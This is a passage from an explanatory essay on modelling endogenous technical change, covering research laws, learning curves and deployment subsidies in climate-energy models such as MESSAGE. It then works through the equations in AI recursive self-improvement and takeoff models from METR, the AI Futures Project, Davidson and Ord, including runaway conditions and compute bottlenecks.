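| Acemoglu model, R&DICE | 0 | Standing on shoulders | Neither |
| ENTICE (knowledge stock) | Between 0 and 1 | Standing on shoulders | Fishing out |
| Hart (productivity, with ς = 0.2) | 0.2 at first, above 1 past 40% of the maximum | Standing on shoulders, then fishing out | Fishing out |
| Learning curve at 20% | 3.1 | Fishing out | Fishing out |

A builder who mixes the two can get the sign of β wrong. Suppose a research model has absolute gains that rise with the square root of A, so β is 0.5. Coppens and colleagues would describe this as standing on shoulders. In *GATE*, that term goes with a negative β, so the builder enters −0.5. If growth starts at 10% and research effort stays constant, growth after twenty years is 5% with the correct β and infinite with the wrong one.

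Mixing them can also give the right sign but the wrong size. For a learning rate of 20%, the exponent on A in the equation for absolute gains is −2.1, while the right value of β is 3.1. If a builder enters 2.1 as β, the technology will improve by 4.7% a year when production grows by 10% a year, instead of the 3.2% given by the learning curve.

Papers also use the same symbol in different ways. *GATE* adapts its equation from Charles Jones's 1995 growth model, and both use the letter φ. In GATE, φ is β itself, while in Jones's paper it is the exponent on A in the equation for absolute gains, or 1 − β. A φ of 0.9 therefore means a β of 0.9 in GATE and 0.1 in Jones's paper, which makes the settled growth rate, λn/β, nine times higher under Jones's definition. Signs can be inconsistent even within one paper. At one point, the working paper by Coppens and colleagues gives the condition for standing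 on shoulders with the opposite sign to its own definition.

The reliable way to find β is to ignore the label and work from the published equation. If the equation gives an absolute gain in A, dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, and β can be read from the power of A that remains.

### Copying a research model at its optimum

Research equations are harder to solve than fixed trends, so a modeller may want to run a research model once, record how fast the technology improved, and use that path in a simpler model. This works almost exactly at the optimum, and a comparison with learning from deployment shows why.

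With learning from deployment, avoiding a tonne of emissions today also makes later abatement cheaper, so the best policy abates until

marginal abatement cost = damage avoided + later savings from learning

In a model where only research improves the technology, cutting emissions produces no learning, so the last term disappears. The best policy then sets the marginal abatement cost equal to the damage avoided, as it does in a model with exogenous progress. If the exogenous model has the same abatement cost in every year, its planner chooses the same carbon tax, emissions and temperature. The only difference is the research spending, which slightly reduces consumption and so has a small effect on future damage and the discount rate.

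In a model where technology improves only through research, the best plan is for governments to subsidise research at once and leave most abatement until it is cheaper. This is close to what Wigley, Richels and Edmonds proposed in 1996.

The copied path stops being valid when the policy changes. The return on clean energy research depends on how much clean energy people use later, which depends on the future carbon price. If governments plan a lower carbon tax, clean research becomes less profitable, so companies do less of it and costs fall more slowly, but the copied path still has costs falling at the old rate.

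This matters because climate economists routinely compare an optimal policy with a much weaker one. *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling* (Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger, 2024) describes an optimal solution for DICE-2023 and a business-as-usual solution, in which the planner ignores the effect of emission cuts on warming and so makes none. An economy that never intends to cut emissions has no reason to pay for abatement research, but with a copied cost path, abatement would still get cheaper every year. An estimate of the cost of starting in 2050 would then assume thirty years of research that nobody had funded, making delay look cheaper than it is.

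The copy also works only if research costs little compared with output. Coppens and colleagues think this is very likely for climate research. The assumption is less safe for AI, where *GATE* allows spending on chips and research to grow as automation makes it more profitable. If that spending reaches a substantial share of output, it changes how much people can consume and how heavily they discount the future. A modeller who took the software path from GATE but left out the cost of the research would then get the wrong answer even under the policy that produced the path.

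## Adding progress that comes from deployment

In a model where progress comes only from research, solar power can become cheap before anyone installs a panel. With learning from deployment, costs fall only as people buy panels at the higher price. Adding this kind of learning to a model therefore changes who has to pay for progress and when it is best to start.

### The learning term

Coppens and colleagues add learning by multiplying the marginal abatement cost by one extra factor:

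marginal abatement cost = (φ × μ / σ) × (X / X₀)^(−b)

X is cumulative abatement, meaning all emissions avoided so far, and X₀ is its starting value. The slope φ no longer falls by itself. Fitting this version to the published scenarios gives b = 0.21, so each doubling of cumulative abatement cuts the cost by about 14%. That is an average over very different technologies. The paper cites historical learning rates of 19% for wind power and zero for hydroelectric and nuclear power. Models that represent technologies separately give each one its own curve, usually with installed capacity as X.

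The factor makes it possible to put a price on what one tonne teaches. Abatement spending in any later year is proportional to X^(−b), so one extra tonne in X lowers that year's bill by

b × yearly abatement spending / X

Suppose the world has avoided 100 billion tonnes and spends $1 trillion a year on abatement. With b = 0.21, an extra tonne avoided today saves $2.10 in each later year. Thirty years of these savings, discounted at 3%, are worth about $41 today if the ratio of annual spending to X stays constant. A planner should pay up to $41 more to avoid a tonne today than climate damage alone would justify.

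### Waiting or starting early

Learning gives a planner a reason to wait, because it makes future abatement cheaper, but also a reason to start, because the cost falls only if somebody deploys in the meantime. Coppens and colleagues show that under cost-benefit analysis, early emissions may be higher or lower than without technical change, depending on which reason is stronger, although long-run emissions are lower. Under a fixed temperature target, learning only weakens the case for waiting.

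An early start is worth most when little of a technology has been built and its future market is large, because the formula for the yearly saving has X in the denominator and later spending in the numerator. Fossil energy has been in use for so long that burning more of it produces almost no further learning.

### Why a carbon price falls short

A firm facing a carbon price cuts emissions until the cost of cutting one more ton equals the price. If its solar installations make panels cheaper, every later buyer gains, including the firm's competitors, so the firm has little reason to count that gain. In the example above, a carbon tax equal to climate damage would leave out the $41, and firms would deploy too little. Coppens and colleagues add a deployment subsidy equal to the learning gain. If a firm can keep part of that gain, the subsidy needs to cover only the part that goes to others.

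A government could raise the carbon tax by $41 instead of subsidizing clean energy if every tonne avoided led to the same cost reductions from experience, but this doesn't work when technologies learn at different rates. A higher tax pays as much for a tonne avoided by a hydroelectric dam, where costs haven't fallen with experience, as for a tonne avoided by solar panels. A carbon tax also reduces energy use, while a clean-energy subsidy on its own increases it.

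Unanticipated learning, in which decision-makers ignore how deployment now lowers later costs, is a fair description of a market where knowledge spreads freely and nobody subsidises deployment. A modeller can use it to forecast what firms will do under a given policy, but not to find the best policy.

### Learning in MESSAGE

IIASA's energy model MESSAGE finds the cheapest mix of power plants and fuels that meets a given demand. Its builders used to enter technology costs as a schedule fixed in advance. Messner (1997), in *Endogenized technological learning in an energy systems model*, pointed out that the cheapest plan then skips the expensive years and adopts a technology once it is mature, as if it would improve without earlier investment. Nakicenovic (1997), in *Technological Change and Diffusion as a Learning Process*, objected, much as Grubb did, that a technology never gets cheap if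 every investor waits.

Messner ran a reduced version of the model, with the whole world as one region, under three assumptions about the cost of six ways to generate electricity.

| | Costs stay at 1990 levels | Costs fall on a schedule | Costs fall with capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of solar panels per kilowatt | $5,100 throughout | $1,000 by 2040 | $1,000 by 2030 |
| Solar panels enter the mix | Not competitive by 2050 | 2020 | 2000 |
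| Energy investment up to 2020 | Baseline | 0.2% higher | 1.5% higher |
| Energy investment, 2020 to 2050 | Baseline | 8.7% lower | 13.2% lower |
| Discounted cost of the energy system | $186.2 trillion | $184.4 trillion | $184.0 trillion |

With learning, the cheapest plan began buying solar panels when their cost had fallen only 10%. Early buying also determined which solar technology supplied most of the output. Total solar output in 2050 was about the same in the last two runs, but with learning nearly all of it came from panels. With scheduled costs, roughly 60% came from solar thermal plants, which use the sun's heat.

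Learning saves 24% more than scheduled costs do, but the difference is only about 0.2% of the cost of the energy system. It also depends on the schedule Messner chose. Scheduled improvements cost nothing, so if the schedule had matched the cost path in the learning run, the scheduled run would have been at least as cheap. In Messner's figures, learning reduced discounted investment by 9.7% and the schedule reduced it by 6.6%. The reduction was therefore about 50% larger with learning, but investment itself was only about 3% lower, not 50% lower as Nakicenovic reports. The change in timing is the more useful result, because it shows the spending needed to bring costs down, which a schedule leaves out.

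MESSAGE now generally runs without this feature, according to *Technological change in energy*, a model documentation page from the IAMC, a consortium of modelling teams.

### Increasing returns and lock-in

Learning is hard to compute because it creates increasing returns. The more of a technology a planner buys, the less each unit costs. Suppose two technologies each have 1 gigawatt installed, the next gigawatt of either costs $100 million, and the unit cost of each falls 20% every time its installed capacity doubles. The planner needs 30 more gigawatts. Buying them all from one technology costs about $1.37 billion. Splitting the order evenly is the most expensive choice, at $1.64 billion, or 20% more, because neither technology gets as far down its learning curve.

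If the second technology instead has a learning rate of 22%, the cheapest plan is to buy everything from it, for $1.26 billion. But a planner who starts with the whole order in the first technology and moves one gigawatt to the second pays about $87 million for that gigawatt and saves only $33 million. Because every small shift raises the total cost, software that improves a plan step by step stays at the starting plan, which is a local optimum.

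MESSAGE used linear programming, which has a related problem with learning curves. The model would install mature panels at the mature price without first installing the expensive early ones. Messner divided each curve into a few straight segments and used whole-number variables to make the model pass through them in order. The solver then had to search through combinations of those variables' values, which took so much computation that the experiment covered only six technologies in one region.

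In *Endogenous Technological Change in Energy System Models* (1999), Seebregts, Kram and colleagues compared this work with experiments in two other energy models, MARKAL and ERIS. They warned that without added constraints the optimal plan would always put everything into the most promising technology. The teams prevented this by limiting how fast each technology could grow, so those limits strongly influence the result. Policy could also switch a model from one outcome to another. In a MARKAL run for Western Europe, solar panels remained uncompetitive under a requirement to cut emissions by 8%, but reached their minimum cost by 2030 under a carbon tax rising to 50 ecus a tonne (the ecu preceded the euro).

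Lock-in is partly real, and Nakicenovic worried that delay would tie energy systems more firmly to fossil fuels. But the planner in these models puts everything into one technology mostly because it knows every learning rate in advance. Gritsevskii and Nakicenovic (2000), in *Modeling Uncertainty of Induced Technological Change*, made costs uncertain and let clusters of related technologies learn together. Seebregts and colleagues report that early experiments with uncertainty in MESSAGE gave a smoother and more realistic mix of technologies, since a planner who might be wrong has a reason to diversify.

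### Evidence that demand drives innovation

A learning curve does not prove that deployment lowers cost, since cheaper technologies also sell more. Grubb, Drummond and colleagues (2021) looked for other evidence in a systematic review, *Induced innovation in energy technologies and systems*. They screened 4,798 search results down to 197 studies and added 31 more found during the review. About three-quarters of the studies covered OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and over 40% concerned renewable energy.

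The review found 27 studies of how energy and carbon prices affect patents, but only three of how they affect the cost or performance of technology. Learning-curve studies measure cost, but few test what causes it to fall. Grubb and colleagues still conclude, from several lines of evidence, that large-scale deployment does more to lower costs than lower costs do to increase deployment.

*Bending the learning curve* (Witajewski-Baltvilks, Verdolini and Tavoni, 2015) cites a much less favourable estimate by Gregory Nemet, who found that learning-by-doing explained only about 10% of the fall in solar panel costs. The two findings are easier to reconcile if learning-by-doing means only what producers learn from experience. Deployment also lowers costs by providing the customers that producers need before they build larger factories. A modeller still has to separate the two effects, because savings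 from scale can vanish if production shrinks, while experience lasts longer.

The response to prices varies widely by technology. Kruse and Wetzel found that in 26 OECD countries, a 10% rise in energy prices increased solar power's share of all patents by about 11% and geothermal power's by about 4%, but reduced biofuels' share by about 6%. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that across 80 countries, a 10% rise in fuel prices led to 10% more patents on clean cars and 3% more on fuel-efficient conventional ones. For buildings and appliances, the one study that estimated a response found no significant effect overall.

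Policies also differ in the kind of innovation they encourage. Carbon Brief's *Why the low carbon transition may be much cheaper than models predict* (2021) reports that higher energy and carbon prices have so far brought mostly incremental innovation, such as more efficient petrol engines from established carmakers, while more radical innovation responded to targeted support. For renewable power, the most widely adopted form of support was the feed-in tariff, a fixed payment for each unit of electricity that usually lasts 10 to 20 years. It was particularly effective for solar power. Aghion's result on clean cars seems to conflict with this, but a large percentage rise in a small number of patents may still be a small amount of innovation.

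This supports the argument for a subsidy alongside the carbon tax, but it is much less useful for estimating the size of the learning term. Studies that account for research funding and material prices usually find learning rates that are lower than those from simple learning curves but still clearly positive.

### Research and deployment in one equation

Most models represent research or deployment but not both. Pasqualino, Peñasco and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling induced innovation for the low-carbon energy transition*, surveyed 24 models from a research programme on energy innovation. Twelve teams reported some form of endogenous technical change, but the survey found published confirmation for only six. Three of the six use learning curves, and the other three represent research. Some of the exogenous models take their costs from another model's learning-curve forecasts. Like a path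 copied from a research model, these costs don't respond when the policy changes.

The simplest combination is the two-factor learning curve:

cost = c₀ × (X / X₀)^(−b) × (K / K₀)^(−a)

K is accumulated research spending, and a is the percentage fall in cost when K rises by 1%. Each doubling of capacity cuts the cost by the same percentage whether or not anyone is doing research, which is hard to believe. Coppens and colleagues suggest an equation in which the two depend on each other:

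change in A = z + ρ × z × E

Here z is research, E is deployment and ρ sets how much deployment helps. Each unit of research yields 1 + ρE units of progress, so deployment adds nothing to progress without research, but there is still a reason to deploy early. The paper also shows that the ratio of the subsidy per unit of deployment to the subsidy per unit of research should equal the ratio of what each unit adds to progress. In this equation that ratio is ρz / (1 + ρE), so the deployment subsidy should be higher relative to the research subsidy when more research is under way.

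The research law can take deployment in the same spirit:

growth rate of A = κ × R^λ × D^δ / A^β

D is yearly deployment, and the deployment exponent δ is the percentage rise in the pace of progress when deployment rises by 1%. Setting δ to zero gives the research law, and setting λ to zero, δ to one and β to 1/b gives Wright's law. A modeller can therefore start from one equation and use evidence to estimate how much research and deployment each contribute. Their effects are hard to separate, however, because research and deployment usually grow together.

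### What improves with use in AI

Use could improve AI in four ways, and current models treat them very differently.

| What use could improve | Figures from 2025 and 2026 | Treatment in current models |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year | GATE improves hardware through research; METR and the AI Futures Model set compute by hand |
| Cost of running AI systems | METR assumes software efficiency rises fivefold a year, from all causes | Improves through research |
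| Training data from users | None that separates its effect | GATE leaves data out |
| Revenue that pays for research | Leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold a year | GATE lets a growing economy pay for research; METR and the AI Futures Model set inputs by hand |

The revenue figure is direct evidence that use brings in money. The capacity figure shows that production is growing, but not how much manufacturers learn from it. If cumulative chip production grew 2.6-fold a year and chips had solar power's learning rate of about 20%, their cost would fall by roughly 26% a year. By comparison, a fivefold gain in software efficiency cuts the compute needed for the same result by 80%. A forecast for the next two or three years can therefore omit a learning term for chips, especially since a hardware trend fitted to recent data already includes any learning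 that took place, and a separate term would count it twice. A scenario in which chip production halts or greatly expands does need a learning term.

For running costs and user data, a useful test is to imagine a developer that raises the same amount of money from investors but has no customers. If its technology would improve as fast, use matters only as a source of money, and the modeller should add revenue to research effort R. If it would improve more slowly, perhaps because customers expose failures that a developer's own tests miss, the model needs a separate exponent δ for use.

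The choice matters for a scenario in which a government allows training but delays public release. If use contributes to progress only by bringing in money, δ is zero, and investors could keep progress at the same pace by replacing the lost revenue. With a δ of 0.1, a 90% fall in use would slow progress by about 21% even if investors replaced all the lost revenue, and with a δ of 0.3 it would slow progress by about half. No measurement establishes the value of δ, so a modeller should run the scenario with δ at zero and again with a plausible positive value.

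The case for subsidising deployment carries over poorly from energy to AI. Grubb and colleagues note that energy suppliers have traditionally spent less than 1% of their turnover on research, compared with 10% to 15% in information technology. Solar panels produce the same electricity as coal plants, so they have to compete on price, while a new digital product can earn high profits because it does something new. Demand already funds AI research without a feed-in tariff. A company that trains on its own users' data also keeps much of the benefit, so it has reason to count that benefit when deciding how widely to deploy. If training on user data improves its products a lot, the market would behave more like the example of the two technologies, where whichever one gets the early orders keeps getting them.

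## Feeding AI capability back into AI research

A more capable AI system can do AI research itself, whereas a cheaper solar panel does not help anyone design the next one. A lower panel price may increase sales, and some of the revenue may go to research, but revenue stays the same if the price halves while sales double. Chan and colleagues point out that older technologies had feedback too, since better chips run better chip-design software. People still did most of the work in those cases, while AI could end up doing nearly all of it.

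The research law covers both cases if research effort R depends on the level of the technology. Suppose a 1% rise in A raises research effort by η percent, so that R is proportional to A^η. Putting this into the law gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λη − β)

Progress then speeds up by itself when λη is greater than β. Otherwise, it slows down unless something outside the loop keeps adding effort. The exponent η, which this section calls the feedback exponent, is close to zero for solar panels. Most of the disagreement about the future of AI is about how large η is.

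### The acceleration threshold

The simplest case is an AI developer with a fixed stock of chips and no human researchers. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort is proportional to A and η is 1. The condition becomes

λ > β

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gets the same result by writing the absolute gain in A as proportional to A^(1 + λ − β), so A grows faster than exponentially when the exponent is above 1.

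Suppose λ is 0.6 and software efficiency starts out rising fivefold a year, a continuous growth rate of about 1.6. With β at 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes 15% longer than the last, and after three years efficiency is rising only 2.3-fold a year. With β at 0.4, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. After two years efficiency is rising at a pace of about ninetyfold a year, and the equation has it reaching infinity after 3.1 years. The two cases differ only in β, which nobody has measured precisely.

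Writers often express the threshold as a ratio, r = λ/β, and say that progress accelerates when r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed depends on the difference λ − β and the starting growth rate, because the equation reaches infinity after 1/((λ − β) × g₀) years. Exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 give the same r as 0.3 and 0.2 but reach infinity in half the time from the same starting growth rate. Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β instead. Both versions have their threshold at 1, but with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's r is 1.2.

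The equation fails well before software efficiency becomes infinite. Ord attributes this to the generation time, which is how long AI takes to produce a better AI. With a fixed generation time, capability can grow faster than any exponential but can't reach infinity on a particular date. In the example with β at 0.4, growth reaches ten times its starting rate 3.7 months before efficiency becomes infinite. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, so the equation implies an unlimited number of improvements within roughly one training run. Developers can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but a modeller should still stop trusting the equation once its doubling time falls below the generation time.

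Ord adds that A measures efficiency, so this equation describes a growing number of AI researchers rather than smarter ones. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### From effective compute to the automated share

AI does not yet do all AI research, so η is below 1, and a model needs a rule for how η changes. The rule first maps effective compute to the automated share f, then maps f to the amount of research.

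Thomas Kwa, who built METR's model, uses an S-shaped curve for the first step. Its equation is easiest to read in terms of odds, the automated share divided by the share that remains:

f / (1 − f) = (E / E½)^v

E is effective compute, E½ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is the speed of automation. With v at 0.35, a tenfold rise in effective compute multiplies the odds by 2.2. That raises the share of tasks AI can do from 35% to 55%, but from 90% only to 95%, and the share never reaches 100%.

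The AI Futures Model uses a similar curve for coding, but with a ceiling of 105%. The share of coding that AI automates can't exceed 100%, but the higher ceiling means that it reaches 100% at a finite level of effective compute. An otherwise identical curve with a ceiling of 100% would be at 95% at that level. METR calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

For the second step, Kwa uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI does its tasks so fast that they take no time, the work that remains sets the pace, and the speedup is

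1 / (1 − f)

Once AI can do a task, extra AI work on it adds nothing.

That assumption is strict. A team with unlimited programming help might run more careful analyses and need fewer ideas from its senior researchers. Economists describe such trade-offs with a substitution parameter ρ (unrelated to the ρ in the deployment equation above). At ρ = 1, one input can fully replace another. At ρ = 0, the relationship is called Cobb-Douglas, and output is the product of the inputs, each raised to a power. Below zero, a scarce input limits output however much there is of the others, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, the relationship becomes Amdahl's law.

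The AI Futures Model sets ρ at −2 between coding tasks, which METR describes as a small degree of substitutability, but the effect is large at high levels of automation. If AI labour on the automated tasks is effectively unlimited, the speedup is 1/(1 − f)^1.5, where f is the share of tasks automated. With 50% automation, the speedup is 2.8, compared with 2 if tasks were not substitutable at all. With 99% automation, it is 1,000 instead of 100. The effect is smaller at first because the model's AI systems start out only somewhat faster than human coders on a newly automated task and speed up later.

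### Three models of the loop

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long AI takeoff, a period of rapid progress, would last. He measured it from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the less capable one. He simulated how fast effective compute would grow as AI took over more of the work. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* traces the model's design to Ajeya Cotra's method of forecasting AI from compute and to a growth model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which machines gradually take over tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the simulation gave about three years from 20% to 100%, with significantly superhuman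 AI within another year.

A 10,000-fold rise in three years is about 21-fold a year. At the thirteenfold annual growth in METR's starting assumptions it would take 3.6 years, so the rate of growth is not where the two models differ most. They differ in what 10,000-fold buys. On Kwa's curve with v at 0.35, it takes the automated share from 20% to only 86%. (Davidson counted tasks across the economy and Kwa counts tasks in AI research, so the comparison is a rough one.)

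AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 replaces Davidson's guess with a trend, extrapolating METR's measurements of time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" needs. An automated coder is an AI that could replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. Coding labour and compute for experiments together determine how many experiments get done. Many of the model's 33 parameters are for a second skill, research taste, which is the ability to choose promising directions, design experiments and learn from the results. AI taste improves as effective compute grows, and continues to improve after AI is as good as the best human researcher and humans are no longer needed.

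The group's previous model, published in April 2025, mistakenly assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. In the research law, this means β = 0, so progress never gets harder. The group had not realised it was assuming this. Correcting the mistake and lowering the estimates of how much AI helps before coding is fully automated delayed the projected date of full coding automation by about two years.

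Kwa's model of February 2026 reduces the AI Futures Model to eight parameters. He dropped research taste, full automation and the link to time horizons, and he combined labour and compute in the Cobb-Douglas form. The last change makes AI arrive sooner, because Cobb-Douglas sets ρ between labour and compute to zero, while the AI Futures Project puts it at about −0.15. Kwa argues that this matters little, because the ratio of effective labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period. The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. Slower automation and a higher β delay that date the most, but neither alone delays it beyond 2036 within his ranges.

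### Working METR's equations by hand

Kwa's model is small enough to solve on paper. Writing S for software efficiency, L for human staff and C for compute, and leaving out a constant that sets the scale, it is

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

The exponent α measures the returns to labour and ζ the returns to compute. The example below uses α = 0.225, ζ = 0.675, β = 0.6 and v = 0.35, with staff doubling and compute growing 2.6-fold every year. These are round values near the middle of METR's ranges, which METR calls educated guesses, so the results show how the model behaves and are not a forecast.

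Begin with the automated share frozen. Staff growth is a continuous rate of 0.693 a year and compute growth is 0.956. Research effort therefore grows at

0.225 × 0.693 + 0.675 × 0.956 = 0.80

As with λn/β earlier, dividing by β gives the rate at which software growth settles, which is 0.80 / 0.6 = 1.33, or about 3.8-fold a year. That is slower than the fivefold annual growth METR starts from, so without further automation, software progress would slow down even though staff and compute keep growing quickly.

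Now let the share respond. Since 1/(1 − f) equals one plus the odds, it is nearly proportional to E^v when the share is high. A 1% rise in effective compute then adds 0.35% to the labour on each remaining task, and adds 0.35 × 0.225 = 0.079% to research effort. Effective compute grows at 0.956 + g, where g is the growth rate of software, so growth settles where

0.80 + 0.079 × (0.956 + g) = 0.6 × g

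This gives g = 1.68, so feedback raises the settled growth rate from 3.8-fold to about 5.4-fold a year, a large gain but not an explosion. Growth in compute still accounts for about four-fifths of g.

If the model starts with an automated share of 35% and fivefold annual software growth, growth dips to about 4.6-fold in the second year because automation is still too low to offset rising difficulty, then climbs. The automated share reaches 99% after about six years, late in 2031. METR's own median is later, mainly because METR assumes that staff and compute grow more slowly after 2029.

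Automation has so little effect in this example because labour has a small exponent. The table below holds staff, compute and software efficiency fixed and varies only the automated share. The last column uses the AI Futures Model's ρ of −2 between tasks and assumes unlimited AI labour.

| Automated share | Human labour on each remaining task (35% = 1) | Research speed under Amdahl's law | Research speed with ρ = −2 |
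|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| 90% | 6.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 65 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 99.9% | 650 | 4.3 | 8.9 |

Raising the share of research tasks that AI does from 35% to 90% speeds up research only about 1.5 times, and raising it to 99% speeds it up about 2.6 times. Evidence from 2026 suggests that these speedups may be too low. Lifland and colleagues concluded in November that AI alone had made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. In this example, AI would have to do about 91% of research tasks to make progress that much faster than it would be with no automation. Anthropic put the share at 26% in August, using a stricter definition. Even allowing for the stricter definition, the gap is wide enough to suspect that α is higher than 0.225 or that Amdahl's law is too strict. At the top of METR's range for α, 0.35, the required share falls to 78%.

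### The condition for a runaway

Software growth settles in the example because β × g rises faster than the feedback term as g increases. The feedback term rises by α × v for each unit of g, so growth never settles if

α × v ≥ β

This is the general condition λη > β, with α in place of λ and v in place of η. At the boundary, software growth speeds up only while staff and compute are growing, and holds steady if they stop growing. Above the boundary, it accelerates even if staff and compute stay constant. In the example, α × v is 0.079 and β is 0.6, so α × v is about an eighth of the value needed to reach the boundary.

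METR's ranges rule out a runaway. Labour's share of the two exponents is at most 0.35 and their sum is at most 1, so α is at most 0.35. The highest v is 0.67, which makes the largest product of α and v about 0.23, below the lowest β of 0.3. Progress could still be fast. With the most favourable values, the settled growth rate is about ten times today's, though compute and staff growth would fall off before software reached it.

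The result also depends on Amdahl's law. With ρ at −2 and unlimited AI labour, the feedback term is 50% larger and its maximum becomes 0.35, which is above the lowest β, so a small part of the range does produce a runaway. When no simulation in a model produces a runaway, readers should therefore check whether the parameters or the form of the equation prevented it.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same kind of test to present-day AI without assuming a particular automation curve. They split the loop into parts and multiply the strengths together:

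(λ/β) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of software efficiency on capability) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. A 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. They set λ/β at about 1, because research inputs and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. For the loop to sustain its own acceleration, each additional point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that each point has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, about 60% of the required effect. They stress that this is a rough calculation and that the effect has been growing.

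This conclusion is sensitive to λ/β. If the ratio is 1.9, the highest estimate Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold falls from 15% to about 8%, and the loop would already be strong enough.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain why a loop that passes the test might later fail it. AI may improve some parts of training much more than others. If two processes each use half of the compute in a training run and AI makes only one of them more efficient, the run will always need at least half of its original compute. The result would be a growth spurt that ends once the other process uses most of the compute. They also distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Software efficiency could accelerate while the economic value of AI does not, so a scenario model needs a separate link from research ability to other work.

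### Why the models disagree about takeoff

Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model give fairly similar dates for the automation of AI research but differ greatly on what happens afterwards. Eli Lifland's version of the AI Futures Model had a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, which he moved to mid-2032 after allowing for factors outside the model.

In Kwa's model, some human tasks always remain, and they limit overall progress. In the AI Futures Model, humans are eventually no longer needed, and research taste becomes the main driver of progress. Coding labour and compute jointly determine the number of experiments, so the effect of extra labour is diluted, as it is by α in Kwa's equation. Taste multiplies the value of every experiment, so doubling it doubles research output. If taste rises by m% for each 1% rise in effective compute, taste alone produces runaway progress when m is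 greater than β, and labour's small share does not enter this condition.

AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. It occurred in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's parameters. In the median case, taste alone did not produce one, and each doubling of AI's speedup of research took 20% longer than the one before. The simulations ranged from a takeoff of a few months to one that faded until more compute arrived. Because there was little direct evidence about research taste, the group estimated m from historical data on how quickly AI passed through the human range in other skills.

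Adding taste to Kwa's equation changes the runaway condition to α × v + m ≥ β. With the values from the worked example, runaway growth would require m to be at least 0.52, meaning that a tenfold increase in effective compute would make AI at least 3.3 times as good at choosing experiments. Kwa's model in effect sets m to zero. METR acknowledges this and presents the model as a forecast of when AI research becomes automated, not of the takeoff afterwards.

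Both models also set compute by hand, so neither can show a takeoff in which faster investment offsets slower software progress.

### Can compute stop a runaway?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a developer has a million automated researchers and a million chips, most of the researchers may be waiting for experiments to finish. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* gives this as the main reason to doubt a runaway in software alone. Epoch AI had found that such a runaway is about as likely as not when research effort is the only input. With compute as a second, complementary input, the acceleration lasts only until compute runs short, and getting more requires building chips. One study of American manufacturing estimated a substitutability of labour and capital equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, and Epoch AI thinks a ρ that low would end a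 software runaway before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, restates the argument in a formula before disputing it. With equal weights on the two inputs,

speed of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × N^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is compute and N is the amount of research labour, both set to 1 today. If compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit, speed can't rise above 2^(−1/ρ). The ceiling is about 6 times today's speed at a ρ of −0.4, and 32 times at −0.2. Economists' estimates for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling somewhere between about 2 and 100 times.

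The ceiling understates the problem, because a runaway can fail long before progress gets near it. What matters for the threshold is how much an extra 1% of labour adds to effort, and this falls as labour becomes abundant:

| Increase in research labour | η at ρ = 0 | η at ρ = −0.2 | η at ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tenfold | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Thousandfold | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

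Progress accelerates only while λ/β is greater than 1/η. At ρ = −0.2, the ratio must exceed 2 at the start and about 5 after a thousandfold increase in labour. Even at ρ = 0, it must stay above 2 throughout, since labour counts for only half of the effort. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) derives the corresponding conditions and finds that when ρ is below zero, growth can't accelerate without limit unless β is negative, in which case a constant human staff would be enough to cause a runaway anyway.

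Davidson replies that studies of manufacturing typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while a runaway would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates of ρ over longer periods are higher, perhaps because firms take time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs, and AI researchers could reorganise quickly. He also thinks a ceiling below ten times today's speed is implausible, since unlimited researchers could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of the software. This last argument is a judgment about AI research, and Davidson admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

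His most important reply is to replace compute with experiments in the equation, because research needs experiments and compute is only a means of running them. When software efficiency doubles, a developer can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips. Labour and experiments then both grow in proportion to A, so effort does too, whatever the value of ρ. This restores η = 1 and the original threshold, λ > β.

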